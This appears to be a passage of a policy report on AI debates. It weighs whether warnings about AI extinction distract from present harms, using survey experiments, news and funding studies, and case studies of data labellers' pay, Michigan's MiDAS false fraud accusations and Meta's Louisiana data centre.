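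The two sides agree even less that the builders know best. Andreessen puts entrepreneurs in charge, but the pause letter says that the creators of AI systems cannot understand, predict or reliably control them, and MIRI's low opinion of the laboratories is one of its main themes. Both sides do share the weaker belief that technical experts should lead. The pause letter asked AI laboratories and "independent outside experts" to write safety rules, and Oldenburg and Papyshev note that MIRI's proposals rely on central, technocratic control. Bender, Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors wanted a say for gig workers, for artists and for migrants whom automated systems monitor at borders. The critics have identified a real gap here, although the Future of Life Institute's later demand for strong public support begins to close it.

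Belief in inevitability is harder to attribute to both groups, because a person can expect AGI to arrive unless governments stop it and still not be a technological determinist. MIRI takes that position, and adds that people could not control a superintelligence once it existed. Yudkowsky campaigns for a ban, which he would have no reason to do if he thought a ban could not work.

The critics' complaint is stronger against the pause letter. Its signatories asked to delay AI development rather than refuse it, and wrote of the economic and political disruptions "that AI will cause". The "Stochastic Parrots" statement on the letter was right that this treats the future as already decided and leaves society only to adapt. But the signatories also wrote that society had paused other dangerous technologies, and gave human cloning and human germline modification as examples. They listed eugenics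 too, and the statement objected that eugenics was a real and harmful practice, not just a potential catastrophe. The first two examples are evidence against determinism, since governments have restricted human cloning even though it has been scientifically tempting for decades.

Accelerationists are also inconsistent determinists. Andreessen writes as though markets and technology were bound to produce abundance, yet he treats stagnation and regulation as enemies that could prevent it. According to Texas Public Radio, he helped to found a political fund that supports pro-AI candidates and campaigns against those who want to regulate AI. Funding such campaigns suggests that he thinks supporters of regulation could win.

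The people who come closest to believing that AGI is unstoppable are those who fear it and build it anyway. Amodei has called a halt "infeasible", and he needs something like that belief to justify Anthropic. A careful company can say that it should be among the first to build powerful AI if someone will build it regardless, but it loses that excuse if governments could stop everyone. The claim that the two camps share a framing therefore describes some company leaders well, but it poorly describes the campaigners who want to close down those companies' main line of research.

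Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree about whether to build AGI, so the quarrel between boosters and those who warn of extinction does not exclude that question. It may still leave out who would own AI systems, who does the badly paid work behind them and who can refuse to use them. Even on these questions, the groups have begun to mix. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a permanent ban on superintelligence at a conference in Washington. He shared the platform with Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump who worries about jobs and the technology industry's political power, and both men demanded accountability from AI companies.

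## Does talk of extinction draw concern away from present harms?

Critics also argue that the debate between AI boosters and people who warn of extinction takes attention that present harms deserve. The largest experiments on this question found no consistent evidence that reading about extinction makes people worry less about bias, misinformation or job losses. Studies of newspapers, research papers and charitable giving provide weaker evidence, and most of them also count against the critics' claim. Talk of extinction may still change whom governments consult and what funders pay for.

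### Four versions of the claim

The worry that talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms is older than ChatGPT. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) trace it to a 2016 *Nature* article in which Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo feared that misguided alarm about AI would misdirect resources. In May 2023, after Geoffrey Hinton began to warn about AI in public, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to notice "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". They wrote that AI already posed real risks, which experts had been describing for years.

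The best-known early argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is Nature's June 2023 editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", published a few weeks after the extinction statement. Its editors compared talk of doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand and wrote that the spectre of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted in Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*).

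Critics mean different things when they say that warnings about extinction distract from present harms. Some mean that members of the public worry less about present harms after hearing about extinction. Others mean that extinction takes up newspaper space that would otherwise go to surveillance or bias, or that it takes up research money, researchers' time or legislators' time. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* makes several of these claims at once, saying the subject could distract "regulators, the public and other AI researchers". It suggests that this might happen because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender focused more on policy in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, arguing that effective regulation needs research into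 real harms.

One version of the distraction claim can be true when another is false. Voters might keep worrying about their jobs while a minister spends a year working on extinction risk, or a newspaper might run a doomsday story every week without changing how any foundation spends its money.

### Three experiments on what people fear

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction draws public concern away from present harms in three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. They publicly registered their hypotheses before each study, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterwards.

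In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, one group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers.

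Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated AI's capability, meaning how likely it was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed up how probable a harm was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 included all three ratings.

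The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. A minus sign means that people rated the risk lower after reading them.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
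| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so three or four could be expected to pass that threshold by luck alone. The adjusted p-values are higher than the raw ones to allow for this.

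The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not lower ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms, and in Study 1 those ratings also rose. Participants were still more worried about the present. In Study 3 they rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though existential risks include human extinction, perhaps because a ten-point scale is too short to show the difference.

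One result points towards distraction, but it did not recur in a later study. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold, so the result deserves nearly the same weight as one at 0.049. The effect is also plausible, since a biased hiring program may seem minor to someone who has just read about human extinction. When Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again in Study 3, however, the rating rose by 0.11, a difference that chance could easily produce.

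The result in Study 2 was probably a fluke of the kind the adjustment guards against. But the two studies differed. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen immediate harm, whereas those in Study 3 rated all of them. Repeating the Study 2 design with a larger British sample would help show whether either difference mattered.

Failing to find a consistent effect is also different from showing that there is none. The published figures for Study 3 imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so the true change in perceived impact could be anything from a fall of nearly 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. That counts against a fall as large as the one in Study 2, but not against a small one. To show that the headlines have no meaningful effect, researchers would have to decide in advance how small a fall is trivial and then rule out anything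 bigger. The paper's title says that existential risk narratives "do not distract", but its results section says only that there is no consistent evidence that they do. Hoes was more careful than the title when she told the University of Zurich's press office, in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

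The experiments are also a poor guide to what happens in newsrooms and foundations. Participants read five headlines once, while critics worry about years of repetition. Critics also worry that stories about extinction replace stories about present harms, such as faulty face recognition. Comparing people who read about extinction with people who read nothing cannot measure the effect of that replacement. And participants could rate every risk as serious, whereas an editor with one front page has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that the experiments weigh against a simple effect on individuals, but considers the questions about agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention still open.

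### The argument step by step

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction claim as a formal argument so that they could examine each premise. They built it from newspaper articles and blog posts, and they offer it as a plausible reconstruction that no single critic need accept in full. It begins with the premise that talk of existential risk has four effects:

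1. Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
2. Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing that the industry should regulate itself.
3. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
4. Political leaders concentrate their proposals for new laws on AI systems that may exist one day.

The argument's second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms that AI does today.

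Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the four effects. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. Technology executives do have a lot of influence over policy, but rich industries always have, and tobacco and energy companies used theirs to play risks down. As evidence that companies pay attention to present harms, Swoboda and colleagues cite Google's withdrawal of its Gemini image generator, whose biased and historically inaccurate pictures the company's chief executive called "unacceptable". Against the fourth effect, they point out that politicians have passed laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

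Swoboda and colleagues also reject the linking premise, because attention to one danger need not reduce attention to another. Existential risk is a broad subject, so people who start thinking about it may go on to consider many other ways AI could do damage. They concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, a person worried about present harms might want developers to remove biased and toxic text from a model's training data, while a person worried about extinction might think this a waste of effort. Overall, they judge the distraction claim "largely unsupported".

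That verdict is fair for critics who say that warnings caused the investment boom or the industry's influence, since they have offered little evidence that they did. Some of the counter-evidence is just as weak. One company's embarrassment over an image generator reveals little about how AI companies usually talk, and Swoboda and colleagues do not test their own explanation of the boom. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and has an obvious interest in the answer.

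The reconstruction also leaves out part of the original complaint. According to Swoboda and colleagues' summary, Nature's editors objected that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the discussion and excluding other people. In the formal argument, that dominance matters only as a cause of distraction. But a critic can object to the exclusion itself, even if everyone remains aware of present harms.

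Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on Grunewald's 2023 check for evidence about trends. Grunewald, who works on AI governance and is closer to those who worry about extinction, looked at policy, internet searches and funding. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" had increased since the spring, when extinction was most in the news.

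Grunewald also used a simple statistical model to separate interest in extinction from interest in AI generally. More searches about existential risk were associated with slightly more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and slightly fewer for copyright. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Grunewald called this weak evidence, because something outside the model could have driven both kinds of search, and people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

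The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League and DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, more money per year after the extinction warnings than before. In August 2023 it gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It also gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. Foundations can take a year or more to change direction, though, so figures from 2023 can at most rule out a sudden collapse in funding.

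### How much of the news is about extinction?

If talk of extinction were crowding present harms out of the news, it should take up a lot of the coverage. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles about AI that news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the articles that mentioned harms, summarise the harms and sort them into categories. An article could fall into several categories.

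Of the 16,312 articles that mentioned harms, 50.6 percent covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, 32.9 percent covered legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, and 7.24 percent covered existential risks. GPT-4o's classifications often differed from those of the human coders, and it scored only 0.60 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but it seems very unlikely that they are wrong by enough to put existential risks ahead of either of the other two categories.

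Environmental damage is an exception. It appeared in only 1.86 percent of the articles, while extinction appeared in almost four times as many. The gap was widest in right-leaning outlets, where 9.1 percent of articles mentioned existential risks and 0.7 percent mentioned environmental ones. This fits the distraction claim for one present harm, but right-leaning outlets may have had political reasons to neglect the environment regardless of any warnings about extinction.

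*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same researchers, covers six countries and uses a more accurate classifier, which scored 0.90. The category that includes extinction appears in 20 percent of the American articles, and socioeconomic and environmental harms appear in 37.3 percent. The 20 percent overstates interest in extinction, because the category also covers ordinary failures. In this category, left-leaning outlets complained that ChatGPT's guardrails were easy to break, while right-leaning ones wrote about the annihilation of humankind. Both studies used the same news database and period, so the second is only a partial check on the first.

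These studies measure how much coverage extinction gets, and they make it hard to argue that extinction dominated ordinary news about AI. They are weaker evidence on whether it displaced coverage of present harms. Counting articles gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item on an inside page, and an average over almost three years can hide a few weeks in the spring of 2023 when extinction was widely covered. The researchers also could not collect most of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, and the missing newspapers probably include some that officials read closely. Tracking coverage week by week would give better evidence, because it would show whether stories about present harms became rarer as stories about extinction became more common. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that the large-scale study of how people talk about AI "remains relatively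 small". Both news studies stop in October 2024, well before the warnings and incidents of 2026.

### Research papers and charitable money

Talk of extinction could affect research by changing what scientists work on or who gets the money. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, provide evidence on the first. From 102,329 papers at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. Of these, 44.6 percent used only the vocabulary of safety, 45.9 percent used only that of ethics, and the rest used both.

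Work on ethics has clearly survived. The share of papers about extinction must be well below 44.6 percent, since "safety" here includes everyday problems such as whether a system copes with unfamiliar data. But the balance depends on which conferences were chosen, and two of the twelve specialise in the social and ethical side of AI. We also can't tell from the totals how many ethics papers researchers would have written if nobody had talked about extinction.

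Roytburg and Miller were more interested in whether safety and ethics researchers work together. In 83.1 percent of collaborations, the authors belonged to the same group. They suggest that the distraction argument helps keep the groups apart, because people in ethics who believe that safety research takes money and talent from urgent problems have little reason to join it. The 83.1 percent figure may overstate the separation, however, because 51 percent of authors with at least two papers in the collection had a record that mixed safety and ethics.

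Evidence on funding is patchier. In October 2025, ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years. According to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025), it will support work on the arts, labour, democracy, education and security. An average of $100 million a year is a lot for this field, and the foundations pledged it more than two years after the extinction statement. This is strong evidence that the warnings did not turn donors away from present concerns. But some of the money will go to the arts and education, and the foundations may not grant all they have pledged.

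Donors who worry about catastrophe also make many grants. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people seeking grants, lists 184 grants in 2025 and 46 in 2026 from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It warns that its numbers are often best guesses. One grant may also be a hundred times larger than another, so these counts cannot be compared with Humanity AI's $500 million. Working out whether extinction risk has taken a growing share of funding would require totals for both causes over several years, sorted by how recipients used the money.

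### Would a shift of attention be wrong?

Even if talk of extinction did take some money or attention from present harms, critics would still have to show that present harms deserved it more. Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, thinks Nature's editors skipped this step. He holds that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

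Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had argued the day before that it was too cold to launch, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophe of 1 in 100,000, but its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude minimum standard for a technology that might kill eight billion people. Aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, so the risk is around one in ten million per flight. Some leading AI scientists put the danger from AI far higher, and Price calls it "little short of reckless" for a scientific journal to dismiss them as fearmongers.

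Critics could object that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a sufficiently terrible disaster. Price replies that this is a problem only for tiny probabilities, and that the experts' estimates for AI are far higher. Many critics would reject those estimates, which Bender and Hanna call fantasy. Price's principle also sets a low threshold for taking a danger seriously, but it doesn't determine how much of a limited budget that danger should get. A foundation could accept his argument and still spend most of its money on biased algorithms, because it knows how to reduce that harm but not how to prevent extinction. Price wants researchers and regulators to deal with both kinds of risk together.

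### Influence over experts and funders

The distraction claim is strongest when applied to institutions. Fairly few people decide whom to invite to a government consultation, which projects a foundation should support and what a new research institute is for. Warnings from famous scientists could sway those people without changing what the public fears or what most newspapers print. The 2026 review of anthropomorphism cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms researchers have already documented.

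At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply to critics that an international meeting naturally takes up global dangers, just as a climate summit concentrates more on global warming than on air pollution. That may justify the agenda, but such an agenda still gives one group of experts more of the discussion than another. The summit's organisers said that existing international and domestic processes were better suited to problems such as bias, so the critics' case depends on whether those processes got the same money and access to ministers.

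Some former supporters of the distraction claim now reject this version too. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, said when Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished two forms of the claim, one about individual opinion and the other about competition between groups trying to influence policy, and thought events had supported neither. In his view, safety and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's efforts since 2023, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

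Narayanan may be right about laws, since one bill can address several kinds of harm. But a place on an expert panel or a fixed research budget is harder to share. Membership lists and grant records from before and after the spring of 2023 would show whether specialists in present harms lost ground. Interviews with the officials and funders who made the choices could help establish whether warnings of extinction were the reason.

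## Which present harms and decisions do critics say drop out of view?

Critics argue that grand talk of AGI hides which company caused a particular harm, what it decided and who could have stopped it. People can worry about bias and job losses without knowing any of this. Three harms can be used to test the critics' claim: the pay and conditions of people who label data for AI systems, false accusations by automated systems, and the local costs of data centres. In each case companies or officials kept important facts from the public, but this had much more to do with commercial secrecy, poor oversight and the weak position of the people affected than with talk of AGI.

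### Four ways a vision can hide the present

A large enough promise can make any present harm look acceptable. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. By the institute's account, he argues that people are not set up to coordinate against climate change and should build more data centres, because AGI has the best chance of solving the problem. The institute objects that this leaves out the political will, international cooperation and help for people who lose their homes that any solution would need. It adds that promoters of earlier technical fixes at least had to show how the fix would work.

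Schmidt, however, openly accepts that data centres affect the climate and claims that the benefit will outweigh the harm. A listener can ask how likely the benefit is, when it will come and whether the people harmed will share in it. Nobody can answer those questions about AGI, so almost any harm looks small beside the promised benefit.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan argues that talk of AGI turns questions about corporate accountability and biased algorithms into puzzles about "consciousness and control". He cites Elon Musk, who once wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. O'Sullivan points out that Musk's own AI company emits 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and pollutants such as formaldehyde in Boxtown, a working-class and largely Black community in Memphis, though he doesn't say over what period. This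 pollution is a matter for the company and its regulators, and doesn't depend on whether a superintelligence would obey people. But Musk made the remark in 2014, nine years before he founded the company, so he can't have meant it to distract from the pollution in Memphis.

The word "humanity" can stand in for the groups who gain and lose, as in OpenAI's promise to benefit "all of humanity", which O'Sullivan quotes. Humanity could benefit on average while warehouse workers or illustrators lost their living, and a promise about humanity gives them no way to object. The AI Now Institute similarly complains that predictions about AGI transforming work present workers as subject to the change, or as collateral damage, when workers know a great deal about how their own jobs could change. Nurses, for example, have had to press for a say in how hospitals use AI in patient care.

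Finally, critics say that treating AI progress as inevitable hides the decisions behind it. O'Sullivan writes that when technology leaders say nobody can stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us". According to the AI Now Institute, the belief that some other company will build AGI if this one doesn't gives governments an excuse to do nothing. The institute cites an earlier race in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. The programme failed by its own standards, and Japan did not come to dominate AI. The race had seemed unavoidable, but the government chose to spend the money and could have decided otherwise.

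O'Sullivan goes further and calls the manoeuvre "neither accidental nor benign", but he offers no evidence about anyone's intentions. Mostly he sets a real harm beside a grand statement about the future, which shows that both exist but not that the statement hides the harm. To show that, a critic has to examine a particular harm and find out what kept people from seeing it.

### The people who label the data

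AI companies need people to label examples of violent and abusive material so that their systems can learn to recognise it. O'Sullivan writes that hundreds of thousands of people do this work, mostly in poorer countries, for a fraction of what staff in Silicon Valley earn, and that many suffer psychological trauma. The best-known wage figures come from Time magazine, which reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of murder, torture and child sexual abuse for OpenAI took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI had agreed to pay their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama replied that this rate covered all its costs and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax.

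Outsourcing did much to keep these wages out of sight. A person using ChatGPT dealt with OpenAI and had no reason to have heard of Sama. Neither company published the wages, which became public because a reporter obtained contracts and payslips. Shoppers know equally little about the people who sew their clothes, but AI, unlike clothing, has been promoted as a way to save humanity.

Talk of the future may still affect how visible these workers are. O'Sullivan calls them the hidden labour force behind "AI safety", a term that does direct attention to the machine. Someone who hears that a company has made its model safe probably pictures an engineer rather than a person in Nairobi reading about abuse for nine hours. This effect is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it. The Time investigation also appeared less than two months after ChatGPT launched, when excitement about AI was rising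 quickly, which probably helped it find readers.

### False accusations of fraud

O'Sullivan also lists police software that sends officers to particular neighbourhoods and border systems that judge whether asylum seekers are telling the truth. He does not give error rates for any of them, but one is available for MiDAS, a program that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse unemployed people of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS could make these accusations without any person checking them. The agency later reviewed more than 22,000 of the fully automated accusations and found that about 93 percent were wrong. The state had demanded that people repay their benefits with penalties of up to four times the amount, and had taken money from some people's wages and tax refunds.

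Talk of AGI cannot have hidden this, because OpenAI did not exist until December 2015 and few people outside the field had heard the term "AGI" by then. The people MiDAS accused had recently lost their jobs, many could not afford a lawyer, and each saw only their own case. The agency could have noticed the pattern but kept using the program for almost two years.

MiDAS was much simpler than today's AI systems, and a case from 2013 can't show whether talk of AGI now makes similar errors harder to notice. It does show that a government can wrongly accuse some 20,000 people without a vision of the future playing any part. It also counts against O'Sullivan's dismissal of audits as technical fixes for political problems, because a review of the Michigan cases produced the figure that proved the accused people right.

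### Meta's data centre in Louisiana

Data centres are the hardest of the three harms to overlook, because they are enormous and people live next to them. Meta is building one of the largest, a campus called Hyperion for training AI models, in Richland Parish in northeastern Louisiana. The parish, or county, has about 20,000 residents and is among the poorest in the state.

The project has grown quickly since Governor Jeff Landry announced it in December 2024.

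| | First plan | With the 2026 expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $10 billion | More than $50 billion |
| Floor space | 4 million square feet | Nearly 10 million square feet |
| Operational jobs | 500 or more | About 1,000 |
| New gas power plants | 3 | 10 |
| Promised savings for the utility's other customers | $650 million | More than $2 billion |

The investment has increased fivefold and the number of jobs has doubled, so each billion dollars now brings about 20 jobs instead of 50.

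Meta and state officials chose the site in private. WWNO's *Tracked changes* (2026), a public radio investigation, found that they had planned and negotiated the project under nondisclosure agreements, one of which Landry signed himself. Residents therefore had little chance to influence the choice before it was made. By contrast, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pitched the project in person to President Trump, Landry and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, whose district includes the parish, according to The Next Web.

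Late in 2024 Landry also enacted a 20-year sales tax exemption for data centres that break ground before 2029, which Quartz (2026) described as central to the state's strategy for luring Meta. State officials have not said what the exemption is worth, according to KPEL's *Meta's Richland Parish Data Center Is Now a $50 Billion Project*. TechRadar's *Meta to receive over $3 billion in tax breaks* cites an outside estimate of $3.3 billion in total tax breaks for the original $10 billion project. That would be $6.6 million for each of 500 jobs, although Louisiana loses the money only if Meta would have come without the exemption. Parish officials separately agreed to cut Meta's property tax by 60 percent once it creates 300 well-paid permanent jobs, and by 80 percent once it creates 500, half the number it now promises.

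The parish has also gained a good deal from the project. KPEL reports that extra tax revenue paid for bonuses of up to $50,000 for local teachers, and that Meta has committed $1 billion to roads, water and sewerage. Given these benefits, a resident could know all the drawbacks and still welcome the project.

### Who decided on the power plants?

Meta's Hyperion data centre needs so much electricity that the local utility, Entergy Louisiana, has to build power plants for it. The Louisiana Public Service Commission, five elected officials who regulate utilities and their rates, decides whether to approve the plants. It planned to vote on the first three gas plants in October 2025, after an administrative law judge had heard the objections and made a recommendation. Muller (2025) reports in *Entergy Louisiana gains regulatory approval for massive Meta power project* that Entergy settled with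 some of the objectors and asked the commission to vote early. The commissioners approved the plants by 4 votes to 1 on 20 August, without waiting for the judge's recommendation. Davante Lewis, who voted against, had supported the data centre but said there were many things he could not verify.

WWNO later obtained the Word file of the motion that the commission adopted that day. The file's metadata lists an Entergy vice-president, Larry Hand, as its author. Two days before the meeting, Hand had emailed it to Foster Campbell, the commissioner who proposed it, and invited him to revise it. The commission's lawyer read it into the record almost word for word, including a passage about Campbell's life. Campbell openly supported the project and might have voted the same way anyway. But the residents who spoke against the plants for hours at the meeting did not know that the company they were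 opposing had drafted the motion.

In March 2026 Entergy applied to build seven more gas plants, using a fast-track procedure that the commission had created in late 2025. Together, all ten plants could supply six times New Orleans' peak demand. *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta* (2026), an article in The Lens by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes the plants, puts the initial price of the new power infrastructure at more than $15 billion.

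The size of the request is based on Meta's forecast of its power needs. The Union of Concerned Scientists and a consumer group, the Alliance for Affordable Energy, asked to see the evidence behind that forecast and behind Meta's figures for jobs and investment. In July an administrative law judge, Melanie Verzwyvelt, ordered Meta to supply it. Meta objected that the information was unnecessary and might include trade secrets. Biz New Orleans' *Judge Rejects Meta Challenge in Hyperion Case* reports that on 4 August she found that Entergy itself did not have the data behind the forecast, that Meta had not shown that the documents contained trade secrets, and that an existing confidentiality agreement would protect any that did. Eight days later the commissioners overruled her 3 to 1, according to McEwen (2026), in *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*.

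Meta's decision about how large its data centre will be is the clearest example of a decision that looks like a fact. When it reaches the commission, it is a figure for electricity demand that the utility must meet, and nobody at the hearing can check it.

The figure matters because the plants will probably outlast Meta's contract to pay for them. The contract for the first three plants runs for 15 years, about half the life of a gas turbine, and the one for the expansion for 20. Entergy says that Meta will pay the full cost of its service during the contracts and that other customers will gain $2.65 billion over 20 years. The project's opponents reply, in Biz New Orleans' *Meta Plan for 7 More Power Plants Draws Scrutiny*, that the gain would vanish if Entergy's assumptions were wrong by just 3.5 percent. They also say that Meta, which sold 80 percent of the project to funds managed by the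 investment firm Blue Owl Capital, could leave after four years. Lane Sisung, a consultant to the commission, told Muller that customers might be left with the remaining costs but that he did not think it likely. Entergy has an interest in making the risk look small and the opponents in making it look large, so Meta's own data would help to show who is right.

The public knows even less about the site's water use. *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, Louisiana Economic Development's announcement of the expansion, mentions Meta's plan to return all the water the site consumes to local watersheds but gives no figure for that consumption.

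The opponents have appealed to a state court over Meta's data. The commission scheduled its vote on the seven plants for 16 December 2026. Hawkins (2026) reported in *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* that local groups had asked a judge to stop the vote. The groups argue that the commission adopted the fast-track procedure without telling the public.

### What did officials promise?

If the critique is right, promises about AGI should appear in these decisions. When Zuckerberg announced that Hyperion would grow to five gigawatts, he said Meta would invest hundreds of billions of dollars in developing superintelligence, according to Digital Watch's *Meta unveils 5GW AI data centre plans*. Fortune (2026) also connects Hyperion with Meta's pursuit of superintelligence.

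Louisiana's officials made different promises. In the state's announcement of the expansion, Landry said the project put Louisiana "at the center of America's future in artificial intelligence" and would help the country lead the world. The rest of the announcement covers jobs, local contracts, schools and electricity bills, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Campbell told the commission that his part of the state needed investment more than any other and that he was willing to take a chance. Landry's vision resembles South Korea's "atoms for development" more than anything in Altman's or Amodei's essays, because he presents the technology mainly as a way to make a poor region prosperous.

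The commission's haste also has an ordinary explanation. Energy Connects' *Entergy to Build Three Gas Plants for Meta’s Biggest Data Center* cites a Citigroup report, which found that the commission sped up its approval after Entergy argued that delay could send Meta to another state. A company that can build elsewhere can get a quick decision without mentioning superintelligence.

WWNO's investigation also describes a steel mill that Hyundai planned to build in Louisiana. That project was also negotiated in secret under nondisclosure agreements. In March 2025 the commission voted on a power line for the mill, and Hand also wrote the motion for that vote. He changed the phrase "maintaining affordable rates" to "ensuring cost-based, affordable rates", which an analyst at a utility watchdog thought could later help Entergy in court. Hyundai's project got much the same treatment as Meta's, even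 though it involved no promise of superintelligence. Two projects are a small sample, but they suggest that Louisiana treats large investors this way whatever they plan to make.

The mechanisms critics describe are still visible in Richland Parish. Officials weighed a promised benefit against present costs, and they spoke of what "Louisiana" would gain when some residents might gain and others pay. They argued from jobs and national leadership, and would probably have done the same if nobody had heard of AGI.

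AGI matters more as Meta's reason for spending $50 billion. If Zuckerberg did not expect to build superintelligence, he might well have wanted a much smaller campus and fewer gas plants. The commission could approve or reject the plants, but it had no say over what Meta would train there or whether the country needed it. The critics are right that this important choice never came before a public body.

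### Texas stops to count

Texas took the opposite approach, at least for a few months. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on connecting new data centres to the state's main electricity grid until regulators had audited them. Developers had to disclose their financing and tax incentives, power and water use, owners, and plans for dealing with noise, light and traffic, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). Opponents in Louisiana were struggling to get the same information.

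The scale of the applications helps to explain the order. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of it for data centres. The highest demand Texas had ever recorded was 91 gigawatts. Many of these projects will never be built, since a place in the queue does not commit a developer to going ahead. That is a good reason to ask for evidence before planning power lines around a forecast.

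National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) noted that the pause might not cover some 50 counties outside the main grid, or data centres that generate all their own power. In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. Campaigners found in October that some construction permits were still getting through, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The agency resumed issuing permits in November, before the audit's findings came out. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reported that one of the first went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre.

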